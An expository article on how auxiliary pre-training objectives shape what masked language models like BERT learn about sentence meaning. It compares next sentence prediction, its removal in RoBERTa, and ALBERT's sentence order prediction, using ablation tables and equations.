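# Auxiliary pre-training objectives and what masked language models learn about sentence meaning

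## Masked word prediction and the question of sentence meaning

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use to classify, compare or search texts. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it mainly by hiding some of the words in a passage and making the network guess them from the words on either side. This needs no human labels, so they could train it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia.

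Masked word prediction is a task about words, but many uses of encoders concern whole sentences, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. So since 2018 researchers have added training tasks about longer units, such as predicting whether two passages were adjacent in a document or which came first. Several of these tasks raised benchmark scores. It is harder to determine whether they changed what the models represent about sentences, because the answer depends on how researchers train and measure the models.

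### The transformer encoder

BERT uses the encoder half of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A short passage will serve as an example:

*Mara left her umbrella on the train. It rained all afternoon. She came home soaked.*

The software first cuts the passage into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 common words, punctuation marks and pieces of rarer words. The passage has 18 tokens if each word and each full stop counts as one. Each token's starting vector is the sum of a vector for the token itself and a vector for its position, since the network otherwise has no access to word order. BERT adds a third vector marking whether the token belongs to the first or second segment of the input.

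These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smaller version of BERT. In each layer the first step is self-attention. From every position's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, compares each query with the keys at all positions, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

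The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and the softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. Large weights from *soaked* to *rained* and *umbrella* would carry information from the first two sentences into the third. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The last layer outputs one vector per token, which has 768 entries in the smaller BERT and can contain information from the entire passage.

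BERT also places a special token, [CLS], that doesn't represent any word at the start of every input. When a task needs one answer for the whole input, Devlin and colleagues feed this token's output, the [CLS] vector, to a classifier.

### Masked language modelling, step by step

Masked language modelling (MLM) starts with a random choice of 15% of the tokens. In the example that is about three, say *her*, *train* and *soaked*. For each chosen token there is an 80% chance that a mask symbol takes its place, a 10% chance that a random token does, and a 10% chance that it stays as it is. The network might then receive this:

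*Mara left her umbrella on the pepper. It rained all afternoon. She came home ____.*

The network has to predict the original token at all three chosen positions, including the one left unchanged. Devlin and colleagues mixed masked, replaced and unchanged tokens because the mask symbol never appears once the model is in use. Since any visible word might be wrong or might be one the network has to predict, the network must also keep a usable vector at every position.

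The loss is the average surprise at the correct words:

$$L_{\text{MLM}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x}),\qquad p(x_i=v\mid\tilde{x})=\frac{\exp(h_i^{\top}w_v)}{\sum_u \exp(h_i^{\top}w_u)}$$

Here $M$ is the set of chosen positions, $\tilde{x}$ the altered passage, $h_i$ the output vector at position $i$, and $w_v$ a learned vector for vocabulary item $v$. If the network gives *soaked* a probability of 0.25, that position contributes 1.39 to the sum, compared with 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

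Look at what the sum leaves out. It contains the output vectors at chosen word positions and nothing else: no [CLS] output, no average over tokens, no comparison between two sentences. Under MLM alone the final [CLS] vector gets no training signal whatever. (In earlier layers other positions can attend to the [CLS] position, so the network may still store something useful there.)

The loss may still depend on sentence-level information. For example, a passage might say that Mara lost her umbrella and that it rained, then end with *She came home soaked*, with *soaked* masked. Many words fit after *She came home*, including *late* and *alone*. The lost umbrella and the rain make *soaked* much more likely, if the network connects *She* with Mara and combines the two facts. But a network that had learned something simpler, that *umbrella* and *rained* often appear near *soaked* in text, would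 also guess well and get the same loss on this passage.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, made the indirect effect more precise. In a well-trained model the product of a context vector $h_c$ and a word vector $w_x$ is roughly

$$h_c^{\top}w_x\approx \text{PMI}(x,c)+\log p(x)+\lambda_c$$

where PMI, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the word and the context occur together than chance would predict, and $\lambda_c$ depends only on the context. Two contexts that call for the same words get pulled towards the same word vectors and so towards each other. Similarity between contexts can thus arise although training never computes it. The middle term is a nuisance, because it brings in plain word frequency. Li and colleagues found BERT's vectors for the hundred commonest words close to the origin and those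 for rare words much farther out and more thinly spread, which distorts distances between sentences too.

### Adding a second objective

An auxiliary objective supplies the signal that MLM lacks by adding a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+w\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

The number $w$ sets how much the extra task counts. Both terms update the shared encoder, which holds most of the weights. Each task also has its own small output layer, usually called a head. $L_{\text{MLM}}$ updates the head that scores vocabulary items, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ updates the head that gives the auxiliary answer. BERT's auxiliary objective was next sentence prediction (NSP), which meant deciding whether a second passage follows the first or comes from another document. The NSP head read the [CLS] vector, and BERT's training loss was the sum of the two losses, so $w$ was 1.

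In *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020) compared six ways to combine pre-training tasks, including summing their losses, alternating between tasks from one step to the next, and introducing tasks one at a time. Some tasks' losses can't simply be summed because the tasks need different inputs. For example, a task about the order of two passages always needs adjacent passages, while next sentence prediction (NSP) needs unrelated ones half the time.

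The prediction heads are discarded after pre-training, so an auxiliary objective can only help later use through what it changes in the shared encoder. A low auxiliary loss doesn't prove that the encoder changed in a useful way, because the head may have relied on features the encoder had already learned through masked language modeling.

### What counts as sentence meaning

Researchers in this area don't share a single definition of "sentence-level meaning", but in practice the term covers a handful of relations. Similarity is the degree to which two sentences say the same thing, as *She came home soaked* and *She got back drenched* nearly do. Entailment is whether the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, if Mara left her umbrella on the train, she left something on the train. Order and coherence concern whether sentences belong together and in which sequence;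 the example passage reads oddly with its sentences in reverse order. Discourse relations are the links between statements that words like *because* or *but* express, as in *Mara got soaked because it rained*.

Two sentences can cohere without meaning the same thing, as "It rained all afternoon" and "She came home soaked" do. Sentences can also share a topic and all words but one yet contradict each other, as in Li and colleagues' example, "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant". Training a model to represent neighbouring sentences similarly could therefore help with coherence without helping with entailment, and might even harm it. BERT's training also uses "sentence" loosely, to mean any contiguous stretch of text. Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) point out in *Which \*BERT?* that such a segment may contain any number of real sentences, or only part of one.

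### Sentence vectors before transformers

Before BERT, researchers had already tried to use neighbouring sentences to teach networks about meaning. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained a recurrent network, which reads words one after another, to compress a sentence into one vector and then generate the sentences before and after it. Training took about two weeks on 74 million sentences from books. The team then froze the encoder and trained only linear models on its vectors. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.858, higher than competition entries that relied on heavy hand-engineering. But the model overestimated how related some sentences were. It rated "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" 4.4 out of 5, while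 the human rating was 2.6.

A much simpler model could use the same signal. *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (Hill, Cho and Korhonen, 2016) introduced FastSent, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, ignoring their order, and predicts which words occur in the adjacent sentences. It trained in two hours. Whether it did better than Skip-Thoughts depended on the evaluation method. With a classifier trained on the vectors, Skip-Thoughts came first on three of six tasks and FastSent on none. But FastSent beat every other model trained on raw text, including Skip-Thoughts, when sentences from SICK were compared using only the cosine between two vectors, with no trained classifier.

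Logeswaran and Lee (2018), in *An efficient framework for learning sentence representations*, objected to generating words at all. A sentence can express one idea in many ways, and a model that has to reproduce the exact wording must spend capacity on the wording. Their method, Quick Thoughts, picks the true neighbour from a set of candidates:

$$p(s_{\text{cand}}\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(f(s)^{\top}g(s_{\text{cand}})\right)}{\sum_{s'}\exp\left(f(s)^{\top}g(s')\right)}$$

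with $f$ and $g$ two encoders and the sum running over all candidates. The comparison is a bare inner product on purpose. With a rich classifier in its place, the classifier could make up for poor encoders, and the classifier is the part one throws away. Quick Thoughts about matched Skip-Thoughts on SICK (0.860) after 11 hours of training.

Devlin and colleagues had a similar motive for NSP, writing that the relationship between two sentences is "not directly captured by language modeling". The earlier results make that plausible but don't necessarily apply to BERT, because those encoders learned only from neighbouring sentences. BERT fills in blanks inside passages that run over many sentences, so when it guesses *soaked* from the rain, it already predicts part of a neighbouring sentence. An auxiliary objective has to teach it something more than it learns this way.

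### Fine-tuning, probes and read-outs

Researchers usually test an encoder by fine-tuning it. For classification tasks, Devlin and colleagues added one new layer on top of the [CLS] vector and trained all the weights for three passes over the labelled examples. A sentence pair goes in as one input, so self-attention can compare the two sentences word by word. The test therefore measures how good a starting point the pre-trained weights are, not what information they already contain.

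*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing, in which researchers run sentences through a frozen encoder, collect its internal vectors, and train a separate small classifier to predict some property from them, such as the tense of the main verb. If the classifier does well, and safeguards rule out that it learned the task by itself, the vectors carry information about the property.

To measure a sentence-level property, one must first choose which vector represents the sentence. This choice is called the read-out. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the two common options as the [CLS] vector, $s=h_1$, and the average over all tokens, $s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared cosines between BERT's sentence vectors with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. The rank correlation, times 100, averaged 29.19 for the [CLS] vector and 54.81 for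 the token average, though both came from the same frozen model. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older type of word vector that does not depend on context, scored 61.32. A trained classifier still performed decently on the same BERT vectors, because training can give more weight to the useful directions, whereas a cosine applies no learned weights.

Most experiments on auxiliary objectives report results on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Six of these tasks recur. The dataset sizes below come from Devlin and colleagues.

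| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 392,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 108,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second, yes or no? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
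| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 5,700 | correlation with human ratings |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,500 | accuracy and F1 |

CoLA tests grammar more than meaning, and none of the six tasks directly tests the order of sentences or the discourse relation between them. GLUE also doesn't require a system to have a sentence vector. The average score varies even between runs of the same recipe. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz repeated pre-training five times for each of three recipes and found standard deviations between 0.20 and 0.27 points, so a gain of a few tenths from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

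### Three claims about an added objective

Papers on new objectives tend not to separate three claims: that the score rose, that the pre-trained vectors now carry different information about sentences or arrange it differently, and that the model handles meaning differently. As an example of the third, if *It rained all afternoon* becomes *It stayed dry all afternoon*, a model that uses the sense of the passage should stop predicting *soaked* for the masked word, while one that relies on word association may keep predicting it.

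A model can score higher without any change to its encoder. Li and colleagues left BERT's weights alone and learned an invertible function that spreads its sentence vectors more evenly, fitting it to the unlabelled sentences of the test datasets. This raised the correlation with human ratings on STS-B from 59.04 to 70.72. An invertible function cannot add information about a sentence, so the gain came from a better way of using the information already in BERT's vectors. A different fine-tuning method can also raise the score of the same pre-trained model. Xia and colleagues cite one that lifted a supposedly weaker model above reportedly stronger ones on GLUE.

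Even where the encoder did change, the new objective may not be the cause. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, raised MNLI accuracy from 84.7 to 85.2 by using larger batches and retuning the learning rate, with the same text and the same number of passes. Researchers have credited many auxiliary objectives with gains of that size.

Inferring a change in meaning from a change in representation fails for a different reason. In one sense the representation always changes, because a new pre-training seed gives new vectors throughout. It can even change without affecting behaviour. If we multiply every output vector $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and replace the next layer's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, every prediction stays the same because $WA^{-1}Ah=Wh$, but the cosines between sentences may be quite different.

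A probe that newly detects something specific, such as discourse relations, is better evidence because it identifies a particular kind of information. It still doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover it from the trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for experiments that intervene on the model.

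It is also risky to infer from a benchmark score that a model captures sentence meaning. Similarity between BERT's sentence vectors has a correlation of −0.50 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other, compared with −0.25 for human ratings of the same pairs. Much of what looks like judging meaning is therefore counting shared words, which can produce a respectable score on a dataset where paraphrases share more words than unrelated sentences do. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their baseline systems, which handled strong lexical cues well and logical structure poorly. They wrote a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs to expose it, but its results do not count towards the GLUE average, so a model could get much better at negation and hardly move on the leaderboard.

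## Next sentence prediction in BERT and its removal in RoBERTa

In 2018 Devlin and colleagues reported that BERT got worse when they trained it without next sentence prediction (NSP). Within a year two papers reported that BERT did as well or slightly better without it, and most later encoders have left it out. Both findings can be correct because the researchers removed different things.

### Building the pairs

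Devlin and colleagues built each training example from a stretch of text, A, followed by a second stretch, B. Half the time B was the text that came next in the corpus, and the other half it came from a random place in the corpus. In their illustration, A is *the man went to the store*, and B is either *he bought a gallon of milk* or *penguins are flightless birds*. The actual stretches were usually much longer, and the two together could fill up to 512 tokens.

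The NSP head had to label each pair using only the [CLS] vector, $h_{\text{CLS}}$. If $p$ is the probability it gives to B following A, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NSP}}=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u^{\top}h_{\text{CLS}}}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a random one, and $u$ is a learned vector. Masked word prediction ran on the same input at the same time. So in half of its training examples, BERT was filling in blanks in a text whose two parts had nothing to do with each other.

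Next sentence prediction turned out to be easy, and the finished BERT got 97–98% of pairs right. This limits how much the encoder can learn from the task, because the gradient from each pair is proportional to $p-y$, the difference between the predicted probability and the label. A pair that the head labels correctly with 98% confidence contributes one twenty-fifth of what it contributed when the head was guessing. The model can also identify many of the random pairs from vocabulary alone, since shops and penguins, for example, rarely turn up in the same passage.

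### BERT's ablation

Devlin and colleagues ran an ablation, which means retraining a model with one component removed. They trained the 12-layer BERT without NSP, using the same data and settings. They also trained a version without NSP that could only use the words to the left of each position. Two of the test tasks have not been described yet. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In SQuAD 1.1, it marks the part of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question.

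| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with NSP | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without NSP | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right, without NSP | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

Devlin et al. concluded that next sentence prediction (NSP) helps because removing it lowered BERT's scores on QNLI, MNLI and SQuAD. These tasks require relating two texts, which is what they designed NSP to teach. The score on SST-2, which uses only one text, hardly changed.

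The pattern is sensible, but most of the drops are small. The loss of 0.5 points on MNLI is about half of what BERT gained on the same task from training for a million steps instead of 500,000. The score on MRPC, which also involves two sentences, fell by only 0.2 points. The table gives one figure per cell and no measure of spread.

That leaves QNLI, with a drop of 3.5 points. QNLI reuses the questions and passages of SQuAD, where the drop was only 0.6, so the content of the task can't explain the difference, but the format might. On QNLI a classifier takes the [CLS] vector of a pair as input, just as the NSP head did, while on SQuAD the model scores each token of the passage. NSP may have already trained the [CLS] vector to support this kind of comparison. But the MNLI and MRPC classifiers use the same vector and lost little without NSP, so this can't be the whole explanation.

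### Removing the pairs as well as the loss

Liu and colleagues retrained the 12-layer BERT on its original sources with four input formats. Two kept NSP. One of these used pairs of long segments, as BERT did, and the other used pairs of single sentences, with more examples per batch to make up for the shorter inputs. The remaining two dropped both NSP and the paired inputs, and filled each input with continuous text up to 512 tokens. One allowed an input to continue from the end of one document into the next, while the other kept each input within a single document.

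The scores below are medians over five random seeds. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that can't be answered from the passage, and RACE consists of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams in China.

| Input format | NSP loss | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment pairs | yes | 84.0 | 92.9 | 78.7 | 64.2 |
| Single-sentence pairs | yes | 82.9 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
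| Continuous text across documents | no | 84.7 | 92.5 | 79.1 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | no | 84.7 | 92.7 | 79.7 | 65.6 |

Text from a single document without NSP beat BERT's own format by 0.7 points on MNLI and 1.4 on RACE. Liu and colleagues concluded that removing NSP matches or slightly improves performance, and RoBERTa went without it. (They chose the format that crosses document boundaries for RoBERTa, because the other one made batch sizes vary.)

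In the two rows with NSP, the auxiliary loss is the same, but the model gets different amounts of continuous text. Switching from segments to single sentences lowered scores by 1.1 points on MNLI and 2.5 on SQuAD 2.0, which is more than the difference between BERT's format and the best one without NSP. Context length evidently matters a great deal, and NSP affects it.

Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *SpanBERT*, found much the same with the larger, 24-layer BERT. Before testing their main proposal, masking runs of adjacent words, they compared two ordinary BERTs, one trained on segment pairs with NSP and one on single continuous segments without it. The single-segment model had a GLUE average of 81.7, against 81.1 for the other. It also scored 1.1 points higher on average over five question-answering datasets, and 2.6 points higher on TACRED, a test of identifying how two people, places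 or organisations named in a sentence are related. When they repeated the comparison with masked runs of words, the single-segment model again had the higher GLUE average, 83.8 against 83.4. These results aren't quite independent confirmation, since five of the six authors also worked on RoBERTa.

The effect of removing NSP varied across the GLUE tasks. On QNLI, where BERT's ablation showed the largest benefit from NSP, both models scored 93.0. RTE, another inference task, was 2.6 points worse without NSP, but it has few examples and its scores are noisy. The biggest gain, from 58.6 to 63.5, was on CoLA, which tests grammar in single sentences. If that gain is real, training on pairs had made the model worse at something more basic than following a long text.

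### One name for two changes

BERT's ablation removed the NSP loss but, according to Joshi and colleagues, still fed the model two half-length segments, which were unrelated in half of the inputs. Liu and colleagues had suggested this only as a possibility. Keeping these paired segments would explain why removing NSP seemed harmful in one paper and harmless in the others.

Write $S_{\text{whole}}$ for the score of a model trained on continuous text, $S_{\text{split}}$ for one trained on NSP's pairs without the NSP loss, and $S_{\text{NSP}}$ for one trained on the pairs with the loss. Then

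$$S_{\text{whole}}-S_{\text{NSP}}=\underbrace{(S_{\text{whole}}-S_{\text{split}})}_{\text{cost of splitting}}-\underbrace{(S_{\text{NSP}}-S_{\text{split}})}_{\text{benefit of the loss}}$$

If Joshi and colleagues are right about the ablation, Devlin and colleagues measured the benefit of the loss, which was 0.5 points on MNLI. Liu and colleagues measured the net gain from removing both the split and the loss, which was 0.7 points. Both results hold if splitting the text lowers the score by about 1.2 points. This figure is rough because the two teams used different code and settings, but it shows that the results don't contradict each other. A model that reads split text can benefit from the NSP loss and still do worse than a model trained with no split and no loss.

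Splitting the input between two documents may hurt because it leaves each masked word with less relevant context. If the two segments are equally long, a masked word in a random pair has 256 tokens of relevant text instead of 512. Half the pairs are random, so the average is 384. Devlin and colleagues used inputs of 128 tokens for the first 90% of BERT's training steps, which leaves 64 relevant tokens in a random pair. Suppose segment B begins *She came home soaked*, with *soaked* masked, and the text before it in the original document mentioned rain and an umbrella. If segment A is instead about penguins, the model can only learn which words generally follow *She came home*. With the original text, it might have learned to connect the sentences.

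Joshi and colleagues suggested, as a further cause, that unrelated text adds noise to the word predictions. The evidence for this is mixed. In the RoBERTa comparison, letting inputs run across document boundaries made no difference on MNLI and lowered the RACE score by 0.8 points. The drop was larger in *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), where packing several texts into one input and letting every token attend to all of them lowered the GLUE score by 2.8%. The amount of unrelated text may explain the difference, since an input in the RoBERTa experiment contained some only if a document ended partway through it.

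### Separating the loss from the split

The comparison still lacked a model trained on split text without the NSP loss, under the same recipe as the other two. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz filled this gap by training three models of the smaller BERT's size on 10 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, with inputs of at most 128 tokens. The first used masked language modelling (MLM) on continuous text, the second used MLM on NSP's pairs without the NSP loss, and the third used MLM on the pairs with the loss. They tracked the models' GLUE scores during training.

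Splitting the text clearly lowered the average score, with the largest drops on the inference tasks, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. On those tasks, the NSP loss recovered part of the drop, mostly early in training, and then its benefit levelled off. It did not help on the other five tasks and may have done some harm. The model trained on continuous text kept improving throughout training, while both models trained on pairs improved less and less.

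Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz think that a model reading split text without any label has trouble learning how one statement leads to another, because it can't easily tell a real continuation from a random one. The NSP label helps with that, but they suggest it soon stops helping because the model can often find the answer from shared words. The early benefit is consistent with a loss whose gradient shrinks as the task becomes easy, although they did not test this directly.

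The result also gives some reason to doubt that NSP mainly prepares the [CLS] vector for comparing two texts, since three of the five tasks on which the loss did not help (MRPC, STS-B and QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same) also use pairs of texts. All three test similarity rather than coherence, so practice at recognising continuations might help with inference but not with paraphrase. That could be a fairly specific effect on how the model relates sentences, or equally an effect on where fine-tuning starts.

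The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz did five pre-training runs with each recipe, and the GLUE average was 78.13 for MLM alone and 77.48 with NSP. The worst MLM run (77.90) beat the best NSP run (77.78), and a t-test corrected for multiple comparisons gave p = 0.0025. This 0.65-point gap is the most reliable figure in the dispute, but it is small. It is half the 1.3-point gap in their main table, which has a single run for each recipe.

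They published no repeated runs for the model trained on split text without the NSP loss. So the evidence that NSP does harm overall is solid for this recipe, but the evidence that splitting causes the harm and the loss partly repairs it is much weaker. The recipe is also about the worst case for splitting, because a random pair in a 128-token input leaves roughly 64 tokens of context on each side. Splitting might do less harm to a model that always reads 512 tokens.

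### What fine-tuned scores leave open

In these comparisons, all four teams judged their models by fine-tuning them on labelled tasks, and none examined the pre-trained vectors themselves. NSP may have added information about coherence to BERT's vectors that doesn't improve GLUE scores, or it may have added only a way to detect changes of topic.

GLUE scores can also be misleading about the quality of a model's sentence vectors. Le Breton and colleagues gave several encoders the same short training in matching related texts, then scored them on MTEB, a 56-dataset benchmark that compares texts by the cosine between their vectors. One of the encoders, DeBERTaV3, had been pre-trained to spot words that a second, smaller network had replaced. The GLUE scores in the table are the ones *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) quotes for the same models.

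| Model (base size) | Training task | GLUE | MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MLM and NSP | 84.7 | 48.1 |
| RoBERTa | MLM | 86.4 | 47.7 |
| DeBERTaV3 | replaced-word detection | 88.1 | 26.9 |

The models rank in the opposite order on MTEB and GLUE. BERT's tiny lead over RoBERTa on MTEB is not evidence for NSP, because the two models also differ in training data, vocabulary and batch size. But RoBERTa's advantage on GLUE did not carry over to its sentence vectors, and the mismatch between the two benchmarks was even greater for DeBERTaV3. A fall of 0.65 points on GLUE is therefore very weak evidence of how NSP affected BERT's sentence representations.

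A direct test would freeze the three models from the split-text experiment and compare their vectors. Averaging over tokens would be fairer than comparing [CLS] vectors, which would favour NSP because MLM alone leaves the final [CLS] vector untrained. Devlin and colleagues also warn that even the NSP-trained [CLS] vector isn't a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

Context length also needs a better control. Joshi and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to BERT's choice of sequence lengths. A model with room for 1,024 tokens could take two segments of 512 each, so NSP would no longer shorten the context available for predicting words. None of the four teams tried this. Until someone does, the results are evidence against NSP as BERT implemented it, but much weaker evidence against the idea of training a model to recognise continuations.

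### NSP in encoders since 2025

Developers of new encoders treat the matter as settled. ModernBERT, released at the end of 2024, has become a common template. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that they dropped NSP because it adds noticeable computation "for no performance improvement", citing RoBERTa and one later paper. Le Breton and colleagues also cite RoBERTa. They trained ten models to test their design choices one after another, but the first, which stands in for the original BERT, already lacks NSP, so none of their comparisons tests it.

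More specialised models also omit NSP. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) leaves it out because earlier work found minimal benefit. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), which trains BERT on chemical formulas written as text, adds that the task is irrelevant to predicting the properties of molecules. Developers of models for particular languages now use other objectives without explaining why they omit NSP. The Icelandic encoders of *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) use MLM with 30% of tokens masked, and *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) uses either masked runs of words or replaced-word detection. For Turkish, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes earlier encoders as pure MLM and adds only a phase of left-to-right prediction before MLM.

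In November 2026, Shtopko and colleagues still named MLM and replaced-word detection as the two dominant ways to train an encoder. They added an auxiliary objective because replaced-word detection produces such poor sentence vectors, but even this objective is about neighbouring words. The model reconstructs each token from the output vectors of two nearby tokens, one on either side and at most ten positions away.

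NSP has survived in at least one altered form. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, kept the true pairs but made the false ones by reversing the meaning of the second sentence. After *The computer screen stayed blank*, the true continuation is *It didn't display any images* and the false one is *It displayed some images*. The two continuations have the same topic and share several words, so the model can't use topic or word overlap to tell them apart. It can't rely on the presence of a negation either, because the reversal removes one as often as it adds one.

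Rezaei and Blanco used this as extra training for pre-trained models, without further MLM, and tested them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. People had rewritten each passage in several ways, some of which change the right answer. The 24-layer BERT's accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.9, and the share of questions it got right for every version of a passage rose from 3.6% to 11.1%, which is still low. The 12-layer BERT's accuracy rose by 2.4 points, but the share it got right for every version rose only from 3.4% to 3.6%. The choice of false pairs can evidently make a difference, at least in the larger model. Sentence order prediction (SOP) creates false pairs differently, by swapping the order of two passages that belong together.

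## Sentence order prediction in ALBERT

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, introduced sentence order prediction (SOP) as part of a much smaller version of BERT. All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so its base model has 12 million parameters where BERT's has 108 million. Lan and colleagues accepted that next sentence prediction (NSP) did little good, but they blamed the choice of false pairs, not the idea of a sentence-level objective. (Their task wasn't entirely new. Other researchers had trained sentence vectors in 2017 by ordering pairs of single sentences, while ALBERT orders longer segments.)

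### Topic and coherence

In a false NSP pair, the second segment has a different topic from the first and doesn't continue it. A model can reject the pair by detecting either difference. Lan and colleagues argue that it learns to detect the topic change, because topic is easier to learn than coherence and masked word prediction already teaches much of it. Knowing that a passage is about trains, for example, helps a model guess its missing words. Once the model can detect a change of topic, NSP provides little training signal for coherence.

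SOP keeps NSP's true pairs, but makes each false pair by swapping the two segments. If we split the shared passage after its first sentence, the two versions are:

- Original: *Mara left her umbrella on the train.* / *It rained all afternoon. She came home soaked.*
- Swapped: *It rained all afternoon. She came home soaked.* / *Mara left her umbrella on the train.*

Both versions contain the same words and have the same topic. Suppose a classifier computes a score $s(A,B)$ from features that ignore which segment comes first, such as the number of shared words. Then

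$$s(A,B)=s(B,A)$$

and the classifier gives the same answer for both versions. It is right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. To do better, it needs something that depends on order. In the swapped version *She* comes before anyone she could be, and the umbrella arrives too late to explain why she got soaked. It's still a possible way to begin a story, so even a careful human reader would get some SOP pairs wrong.

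SOP also gives the model more useful context for predicting masked words. Both segments always come from the same document, so all 512 tokens of a full input are relevant, compared with an average of 384 under NSP. Replacing NSP with SOP therefore changes both the sentence task and the context available for word prediction.

### No sentence loss, NSP and SOP compared

Lan and colleagues trained three versions of the base model, one with no sentence loss, one with NSP and one with SOP, each for 125,000 steps on books and Wikipedia. The first three rows show accuracy on the pre-training tasks, measured on passages from the SQuAD and RACE development sets. The other rows show results after fine-tuning.

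| Test | No sentence loss | Trained with NSP | Trained with SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM accuracy | 54.9 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| NSP accuracy | 52.4 | 90.5 | 78.9 |
| SOP accuracy | 53.3 | 52.0 | 86.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.6 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.1 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MNLI | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| SST-2 | 89.9 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| RACE | 61.7 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Average after fine-tuning | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

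SOP had the best average, mostly because it beat NSP by 2.8 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.7 points on RACE, which both involve passages of several sentences. On SST-2, which uses single sentences, SOP scored 0.8 points below NSP. The gain doesn't seem to come from better word prediction, since the SOP model had the lowest MLM accuracy of the three.

That pattern fits a benefit for relating sentences, but the scores are less reliable than they look. The model trained with NSP scored 1.2 points higher on SST-2 than the one trained with no sentence loss, although SST-2 inputs have no second text to relate, so differences of about a point can arise for other reasons. The small MNLI gain is also doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports an MNLI score of 81.6 for the same SOP model, level with NSP.

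A change that has nothing to do with sentences can also move the average by this much. When Lan and colleagues cut ALBERT's word vectors from 128 entries to 64, the average fell from 80.1 to 79.0, exactly as it did without SOP, and the SQuAD 2.0 score fell by 2.5 points. The drop in the average without SOP is therefore not enough by itself to show that SOP teaches the model coherence.

The cross-task scores are more informative because the two explanations of NSP predict different results. A model trained on NSP should detect swapped segments if NSP teaches coherence, but should accept both orders and score about 50% on SOP if NSP teaches only topic. The NSP model scored 52.0% on SOP, while the SOP model scored 78.9% on NSP. Lan and colleagues concluded that NSP "ends up modeling only topic shift".

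### Scoring a head on the other task

Lan and colleagues don't explain how they tested a model on a task for which it had no trained classifier. They could have trained a new classifier on each frozen encoder or run the existing head on the other task's pairs.

The existing head is more likely. Google Research's *create_pretraining_data_google.py* (2019), which prepares ALBERT's training data, has a single setting for choosing NSP or SOP pairs. It stores the label in the same field for both tasks, with 0 for a true pair and 1 for a false one, so a head trained on one task can run on the other without changes.

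The model trained with no sentence loss provides stronger evidence, since it scored 52.4% on NSP, which is close to guessing. But Lan and colleagues argue that masked word prediction teaches a model about topic, and that topic is enough to solve most NSP pairs. A newly trained classifier should have found some of that information. The low score makes sense if the head was untrained, in which case it doesn't measure what the encoder had learned.

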